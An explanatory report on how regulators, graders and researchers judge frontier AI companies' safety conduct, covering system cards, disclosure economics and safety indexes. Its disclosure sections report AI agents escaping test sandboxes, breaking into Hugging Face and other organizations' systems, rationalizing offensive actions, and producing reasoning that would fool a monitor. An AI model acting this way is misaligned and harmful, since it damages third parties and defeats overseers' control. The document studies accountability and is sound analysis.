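# How outsiders measure the safety conduct of frontier AI companies

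## What outsiders try to measure and what they can see

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. All three have published policies on how they intend to prevent their models from causing severe harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Regulators, insurers, customers, researchers and reporters want to know whether the companies behave as safely as these policies suggest. These outsiders rely mostly on documents that the companies choose to publish. They also use product tests, leaks, lawsuits, accounts from former staff and, recently, findings from assessors whom the companies let in.

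### Terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, but definitions of "near" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (online copy of the law in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that matched last year's best model using fewer than 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer under the first definition but not under California's.

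*Safety conduct* is what a company does to reduce severe risks from its models, as distinct from what it says or promises. It includes testing models before release, protecting them against theft, monitoring them in use, and deciding to hold a model back. SB 53's threshold for severity is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Some outside judges look at more than severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gives letter grades to nine companies, also covers user privacy and military work.

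A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks. Many of the actions in these frameworks are conditional. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer adds security measures and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons. A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk report* is a company's written argument that the risk from its models or their use is acceptably low. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report. For that report, Anthropic shared internal material with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and answered METR's questions.

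*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems available only to the developer. Charnock and colleagues reject that restriction because it leaves out models that are sold to the public but also do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for release to third parties and covers internal use in separate clauses. Anyone comparing two claims about how much a company "deploys" its models should check which meaning each claim uses.

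*Compute* is computing power, measured in operations, chip-hours or money. A company's *compute split* is how it divides its compute among safety research, capabilities research and customers. The best-known promise about this split is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give one safety program 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

### Promise, practice and result

People arguing about AI companies often confuse what a company promises, what it does and what results. With biological weapons, the promise might be a line in a safety framework saying that the company will test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge. The practice is the testing itself, including whether it took place before the release, whether the testers tried hard to draw out that knowledge, and whether a bad finding could have stopped the launch. The result is whether anybody gets usable help from the model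 in making a weapon.

Any one of these can be good while the others are bad. A company can keep its promise to test by running a weak test, and another may test carefully without having promised to or telling anyone. Results also depend on luck. A careless company that runs a 2% risk of disaster each year still has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, so a clean record over the short life of this industry is weak evidence of care.

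Safety conduct is what a company does in practice, which is harder for outsiders to see than its promises or its results. Companies publish their promises, and outsiders can measure some results by testing released models or counting reported incidents. The Future of Life Institute tries to grade the three separately, with one domain for framework texts, another for implemented risk assessments and a third for demonstrated outcomes. But its information about the implemented assessments still comes largely from the companies' own documents. The effect of frameworks depends on how well companies carry them out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outside checks on that remain limited because public information is scarce and no standardized external audit exists. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, though each company still writes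 its own.

### The sources of evidence

The table sets out nine sources from which outsiders piece together a company's practice.

| Source | Who controls it | When it arrives | What it can show | Most likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports (system cards, risk reports) | The company | With a release, or on the company's schedule | Tests, safeguards and the company's reasoning | Bad findings shrink or drop out |
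| Framework text | The company, within legal minimums | Before the conduct it governs | Promises, and later changes to them | Wording loose enough to fit almost any conduct |
| Answers to surveys | The surveyor picks the questions; the company decides whether to answer | Weeks after the questions go out | Practices that companies do not usually publish, such as whistleblowing rules | Companies with good answers reply more often |
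| Outside testing of public models | The tester, within the company's terms of use | After release | How the product behaves | Blind to internal models and to decisions; models may behave differently under test |
| Leaks | The leaker | Unpredictably | Internal documents and disputes | Conflict over routine; missing context |
| Former employees' testimony | The speaker, within any confidentiality agreement | Often long after the events | How managers reached decisions and treated objections | Unhappy leavers speak more; knowledge ages |
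| Journalism | Reporters and editors, who depend on their sources | Days to years after the events | Practices that companies have not disclosed | Failures and famous companies get the attention |
| Court and regulatory records | Courts, agencies and litigants | Often years later; some filings stay confidential | Internal documents, and statements that carry penalties if false | Only conduct that drew a lawsuit or falls under a law |
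| Invited assessment | Company and assessor, by contract | After the company has reviewed the findings | Non-public systems, records and staff | Narrow scope; an assessor's wish to be asked back |

The sources that companies control least tend to be late or narrow. Product testing is quick and fairly independent, but it doesn't show who approved the release. Court records can reveal a company's internal messages years after the decisions they concern.

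Invited assessment can combine inside access with an outside judge, but how far it does so depends on terms in which the company has a large say. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it also means that the public first hears of a problem after the company has had a chance to repair it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the pilot program looks much more restrictive in NPR's *OpenAI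 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes open questions about the assessors' independence and the state of their science.

Many regulatory records never become public. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and so are the reports of critical safety incidents that developers must file within 15 days. State officials may therefore know a good deal about a company's conduct that other outsiders don't.

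### When a company says nothing

Most of what outsiders would like to know has not been published by any company, so they have to decide how to interpret the missing information. A company that has disclosed no test of its monitoring system may never have run one, or it may have run a thorough one and kept the details from attackers and rivals. The *AI Safety Index*, which also has to assume that official reports are truthful, acknowledges difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that secrecy about training data can protect intellectual property and security or conceal problematic practices.

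Economists have a classic argument that a company's silence should reveal its poor practices. Suppose three companies have safety practices worth 100, 50 and 20 points, and outsiders credit any silent company with the average of all the silent ones. If all three stay silent, each gets about 57. The best company gains by disclosing, which lowers the average for the other two to 35, so the middle company gains by disclosing too. Only the worst company stays silent, and outsiders can correctly infer its score. Economists call this *unraveling*.

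Full disclosure breaks down when companies lose too much by publishing. Suppose each company that publishes loses 35 points through leaked secrets and weakened security. The best company still gains 65, so it discloses. The middle one would gain only 15, less than it expects to get by staying silent, so it stays silent alongside the worst, and outsiders can no longer tell the two apart. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the general condition: full disclosure can hold only if what a company loses by disclosing never exceeds the value of what it would reveal. Frontier developers have secrets worth keeping, so the condition probably fails for some of what outsiders most want to know. Outsiders therefore have reason not to read every silence as guilt, though a company with something to hide can use the same losses as an excuse.

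*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs, an enterprise AI company, published its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. The company was still among the three most transparent of the 13 scored. Outsiders could not infer from the missing figure that its practices had got worse.

What companies do publish can also mislead, even when every statement is true. *Selective disclosure* is the release of favorable information while unfavorable information stays hidden or hard to find. Tobacco is the standard example. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a California state report on how tobacco companies distorted public understanding although the evidence was available. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets, notes that sellers in practice delay or bury bad news, and that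 they can curate voluntary model cards, which are similar to system cards, in the same way.

*Selection bias* arises when the cases outsiders can see differ systematically from those they cannot. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey were the five with the highest overall grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise a grade, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Outsiders cannot separate these effects using the grades alone. Selection bias can also make a company look worse than it is. Contented employees rarely contact reporters, and a company whose staff feel free to complain may get more bad press than one whose staff are afraid to.

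Evidence of a company's conduct also reaches outsiders after a delay. An incident that a developer reported to California in January 2026 would appear in the state's public summary no earlier than January 2027, without the company's name. The delay matters more than it would in a slower industry because AI companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company alters its models and the software around them.

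### Where the views part

People disagree about which sources to trust. Companies argue that they should report on themselves because nobody else understands their systems as well or can judge as quickly which details are dangerous to publish. People who grade companies on the public record answer that common criteria let outsiders compare companies and shame those that lag behind, even if each company writes its own evidence. Others trust insiders, leaks and reporters because no company edits what they reveal. Still others want assessors inside the companies, with access to systems and staff, and some rely on the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check.

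Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. This is a difficulty for all five, and more auditors would not help much with it. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Reading safety frameworks closely is an easy and useful way to judge companies if written commitments predict what companies do; otherwise, graders are assessing only the writing. Internal use of models is harder to assess from public evidence because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, it lacks the outward signals of a release. A company's most capable model may work for months where no outside tester can reach it. The share of compute that a company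 devotes to safety research would be a good measure of its priorities, since those chips can't be used for anything else at the same time, but Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Inside access might settle all of these questions, provided that companies could not mislead their assessors.

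## The companies' case for reporting on themselves

The developers' first argument is that they know their models best. They have the training records, versions of each model that the public never gets, and logs of how their own employees use it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but don't replace them. The Forum sees three uses for outsiders: confirming a company's results, testing its models by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks.

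Some tests also need a frontier developer's equipment. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it retrained them itself to see whether a malicious user could make them dangerously capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organizations outside the major AI laboratories had the infrastructure or skill to repeat the work. Instead, it spent several weeks showing outside experts its methods and results, changed the procedure on their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

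This is a good argument for letting developers run the tests, but it doesn't show that they should also decide what others learn about the results. Developers justify that control with arguments for confidentiality.

The companies' most persuasive argument is that disclosure can help attackers. A full description of how a company blocks requests for weapons advice also helps them get around the block, and the Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could make those safeguards easier to exploit. The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the information they need, to protect training data and other intellectual property.

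OpenAI's contracts go further than either reason requires. According to excerpts it published in 2025, assessors must get its written approval before they publish, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model is confidential. OpenAI says it reviews their papers for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the findings. It has approved reports by METR and others. But the terms apply equally to embarrassing and dangerous results, and readers of an approved report can't tell what OpenAI asked the assessor to remove.

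Another argument for secrecy is that disclosure speeds up the race between developers. The Forum's report doesn't use it, but rivals do learn from published results what is possible, and they can copy published methods. OpenAI describes an accidental example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). One of its unreleased models posted an improved training method to a public contest for training small language models in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

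A rival would learn nothing of this kind from most of what outsiders ask about safety conduct, such as whether a test took place before a release. Secrecy can also intensify a race, because companies that can't see one another's precautions may assume the worst. Anthropic now supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which would require companies to disclose more than they do today.

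### What a reader can check

Outsiders can test some of the statements in system cards, but many others can't be checked from outside. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 gave results on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure how well a model finds unknown software flaws. Outsiders could run the same tests on the released model, but they would probably get lower scores because Anthropic runs such tests without the safeguards it adds for the public. The Forum concedes that a proper replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

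Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports that the model tried to escape from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Anthropic emphasized that these were adversarial experiments with tasks that the model could complete only by escaping. Nobody can confirm the 1.5% without Anthropic's logs, but it is fairly believable because a company gains little by inventing misbehavior. The figure doesn't measure how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

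Other passages are too vague to be wrong. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini stated that the training data included public information and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave this description zero points as an account of how OpenAI acquires its data.

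A risk report, such as Anthropic's on sabotage, adds an argument from the evidence to a conclusion. The Forum says reviewers of such arguments need to see a specific claim (for instance, that a model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon), the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it, and the conditions under which it holds. Any careful reader can check whether the steps follow, but checking the evidence requires inside access, which METR has had for some of Anthropic's reports. The Forum notes that the documents describe intended designs, which may differ from what the company runs. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

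Companies can choose to make more checking possible. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Much as in a risk report, Anthropic argued that the misbehavior was serious but unlikely to arise in ordinary use. It released the transcript of the most worrying run, so anybody can read what the model did and the reasons it gave. But readers have to trust Anthropic's statement that it found no other cases as bad. That claim rests on an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. Anthropic also reports that the misbehaving model's stated reasoning would have fooled one of its new monitoring systems, which raises some doubt about the search as well.

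### Bad news that the companies published

The best evidence for the developers' view is that they have published facts that embarrassed them. This evidence is stronger if they could have withheld those facts.

OpenAI probably could have kept quiet about the model that posted to the contest. This model could work alone for very long periods, and during limited use by OpenAI's staff it got around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. The company's existing tests had not predicted this. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access. The contest posting was public, but outsiders learned only from OpenAI that the model had broken out of its sandbox to make it. Customers didn't have the model, and anything OpenAI might have told California's officials under SB 53 would have stayed confidential. Its account, published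 on July 20, 2026, therefore comes close to an unprompted disclosure.

OpenAI also wrote in the account that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks before. On July 11, however, OpenAI *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The statement may well have been accurate, because those agents were in an evaluation that ran without the new safeguards, but few readers would have guessed that it left out such an event.

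OpenAI had much less choice about disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and had told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day. It deserves some credit for speed, but by then Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack and knew that OpenAI had found the stolen credentials. Hiding the link would have been difficult, and risky with a criminal complaint open.

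The technical report that OpenAI published in August is better evidence of candor because it includes facts that Hugging Face could not have discovered from its own records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* lists the main admissions: an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on June 27, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

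Still, OpenAI wrote the report under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies had been demanding details since July. Fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. European law might not have required OpenAI to disclose what happened. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage. Outside investigators published their own analysis on the same day, which made omissions riskier, but Jackson and Ford (2026) stress in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and limited what they saw.

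Anthropic's first disclosure, on July 30, is stronger evidence. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had managed to reach had not noticed. The news might have come out anyway once Anthropic had warned the victims, but the company could have avoided having anything to disclose by not searching. Outsiders have a better chance of exposing such episodes when they run the tests themselves. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges.

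Anthropic's first account was too favorable to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of *alignment*, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thought the models had slanted the evidence toward that belief. When it reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and it found while assembling transcripts for METR. It admitted that its system cards had described only milder forms of the behavior. Anthropic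 made all these corrections itself, and for almost two months outsiders had little way of knowing that the July account needed them.

Pausing training costs a company more than publishing a report. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company announced another pause on September 25, after an agent had reached the internet from a test five days earlier despite the new controls. The company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more simulated attacks on the system.

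Outsiders couldn't see the training runs, so they couldn't tell which work had stopped and which had continued. Competitors would have little reason to copy a pause they couldn't confirm. OpenAI was also under scrutiny by September. Reporters were covering its agents' intrusions into government websites, and Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

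Mills's sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. Most are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which makes the number less alarming. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of only a small fraction of them, and the companies largely chose which ones.

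### When the results don't support the conclusion

A company can report all its test results accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, made this objection in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that the models were safe.

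OpenAI, for example, didn't say how it had concluded from its biology tests that o3 was still below its threshold for high risk, or what score would have changed its mind. The company stated that its models were nearly able to give novices real help in making known biological threats, which would have put them over the threshold. It published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning that it could hardly measure any further improvement.

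Tests like these can be reassuring only when the model does badly. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a test nine times in ten and a harmless one half the time. A fail divides the odds that the model is dangerous by five, but a pass multiplies them by 1.8. OpenAI may have been right about o3 anyway, since a model can beat experts on written questions and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. In that case its conclusion depended on o3 having the first ability but not the second, and Stein-Perlman could find no published evidence from OpenAI on that point.

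Stein-Perlman also argues that companies' tests don't get models to perform as well as they can. On part of a test of AI research skills, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran it, but the same model had scored 0.51 when METR did. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on a similar test and later recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Repeated attempts can easily make that much difference, since a model that succeeds in 15% of single tries will succeed at least once in eight independent tries about 73% of the time. The higher figure is the better guide to danger if a user can keep trying and recognize a success. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking the examples, because public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison.

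The companies have changed some of this. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had experts try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses no requests. The experts judged how much it would help a novice, the question the o3 tests left open, and OpenAI described the exercise in its system cards. Progress elsewhere was partial. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with a reporting standard called STREAM and still found areas where companies reported little.

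Developers have also become more willing to treat a model as dangerous without proof. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Stein-Perlman's objection is much weaker for such models, because a strong score now leads to precautions. But outsiders have even less evidence about whether the precautions work than about test scores.

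No company appears to have answered Stein-Perlman directly, but their publications include arguments that could serve as a reply. The Forum points out that the field has no technical standards for these tests and that methods are still developing. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company must also start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to withdraw access. On this view, critics expect too much of the published scores, which are only one part of the case for a release.

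That is a reasonable defense of imperfect tests, and the incidents of 2026 support it, since pre-release testing at OpenAI and Anthropic failed to predict what their models did. But it doesn't explain why a company would leave out how it interprets its own scores. Stein-Perlman asks companies to describe how they interpret their scores and to say which results would change their minds, and thinks both should be easy to do. Neither would reveal much to an attacker or a rival.

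## The case for grading companies on the public record

Comparing AI companies in public can get better explanations out of them. Graders list the practices a careful company should have, look for each one in the published record, and score every company against the same list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives several reasons for doing this.

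When one company adopts a precaution, its rivals can't easily call it impractical. In 2025 a company declined to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score AI companies, because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. But Wan and colleagues report that the three highest scorers that year all sold mainly to businesses.

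Regular scoring also makes it harder for a company to drop a commitment quietly. xAI's draft safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and xAI removed them from the final framework it published in August. Stelling and colleagues take this example from AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's website, which scored companies on their safety practices. Graders have also drawn attention to the pledges to pause development that four leading companies have since weakened.

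Finally, graders hope that publicity will change what companies do, since companies want to attract staff and stay on good terms with regulators. The transparency index offers some evidence that publicity can change what they publish. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies using only public information, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, 14 did, and the average rose to 58. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of it was easy to provide, such as statements by several companies that they used no human labor to create training data.

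The pressure on companies to submit reports didn't last. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies the researchers approached in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral, a French AI company, stopped preparing their own reports.

The evidence that grades change safety conduct is weaker than the evidence that they change disclosure. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claimed that the Institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an interest in believing this, and he didn't name a practice that any company had changed.

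### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The Institute chose nine companies, mostly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April and whether they were still investing in new models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had fallen out of the top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition.

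The Index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a topic on which the Institute's staff collect facts, and it has no score of its own. Under "bug bounties", for example, reviewers could read that Anthropic pays outsiders up to $35,000 for a new universal method of defeating its safeguards, while xAI's program covers ordinary security flaws but not the model's behavior.

Staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026. They had also sent each company a survey of 35 questions (34 by the form's count) on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal deployment, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

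Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence. Each graded only the domains in their field, giving every company one letter per domain on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The grades reflect absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail. In risk assessment, a C means partial assessments with little outside input and serious harms mostly under control, while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score.

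| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
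| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers could weight indicators as they liked, but each domain counts for one sixth of the final average. A company can therefore make up for a low score in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling superhuman AI, by publishing more about its products.

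Converted to points in the order of the table, Anthropic's letter grades are 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, an average of 2.55. OpenAI's are 2.3, 2.0, 2.3, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7, an average of 2.10. The official scores are higher because the Institute averaged exact numbers and apparently rounded the letters down. Anthropic's official score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. The rounding also seems to have confused the Institute, whose table gives OpenAI a C overall while its text gives a C+.

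Without the grades for information sharing, Anthropic's average falls to 2.40 and OpenAI's to 1.98. The gap between them narrows only from 0.45 to 0.42, so Anthropic's lead doesn't depend on those grades. Most of the lead comes from governance and current harms. A reader interested only in severe risks might count just risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, where Anthropic averages 2.10 and OpenAI 1.97. That gap is too small to mean much, since rounding can lower a single grade by up to 0.4.

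The order at the bottom is no more certain. Z.ai officially beats Alibaba by 0.01, but using the rounded letter grades would put Alibaba ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. But the gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is much too large for rounding to explain.

### Grading the frameworks alone

Stelling and colleagues studied only what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. They scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage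 from cyberattacks.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it addresses in an exemplary way. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the sentence it thinks they misread.

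Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard that other industries took decades to reach.

A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 75%. Each averages 42.5%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 75%. In the same way, frontier developers could triple the median score by adopting practices their peers already use.

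The room for improvement is largest in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive with special responsibility for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have long had risk officers and auditors, so not knowing how to appoint them isn't a plausible excuse for a frontier developer. Developers have a better excuse for failing to state how much risk they accept, a criterion on which every company scored below 25%.

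However, a company could reach 54% by copying its rivals' sentences. The study gives credit for making a commitment, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model or whether a promised auditor would be competent. They also acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which placed third.

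### Grading disclosure alone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is simpler because it measures only what companies disclose. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, including the sources of training data, the energy used in training, and whether outsiders could repeat the company's safety tests. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% before discussing the rest. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

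The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the researchers had kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the drop doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became. Some companies stopped publishing figures they used to disclose, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute, which is better evidence of a decline in transparency.

The scores also depend on how much work a company puts in. After the first round of scoring, companies could correct the researchers and supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. IBM's 95 is good evidence that the company is open, but not that it handles dangerous models better than Anthropic does.

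### What silence is worth

In the transparency index, a company that publishes nothing about a topic gets no point for it, which is correct by definition because the index measures disclosure. A company can even earn some points by admitting that it doesn't have a figure and naming the supplier who does. But when graders of safety conduct mark a company down for silence, they are inferring how it behaves, and they may be wrong.

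Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave the classic defense of this inference in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Their reasoning, known as the unraveling argument, fails when disclosure costs too much, and it can also fail for other reasons.

The argument assumes that outsiders know the company has the information. A company that never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons has no result to hide, but outsiders can't distinguish its silence from the silence of a company that found an alarming result. Ignorance is an innocent explanation when a used-car seller says nothing, but for a frontier developer it is hardly better than hiding a bad result, because failing to run the test is also bad conduct.

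The argument also assumes that companies can't get away with lying. If nobody can check a claim, the worst company can publish the same reassuring sentence as the best, and outsiders learn nothing from whether a company publishes it. This is a serious problem for statements about internal monitoring, but a much smaller one for tests that outsiders can repeat on a released model.

For the economists' argument to hold, outsiders must also notice when a company leaves something out. Few customers read system cards, and fewer would spot a missing test. A grader's table makes the omission obvious by showing an empty cell for that company. A public index therefore makes the argument it relies on more likely to hold.

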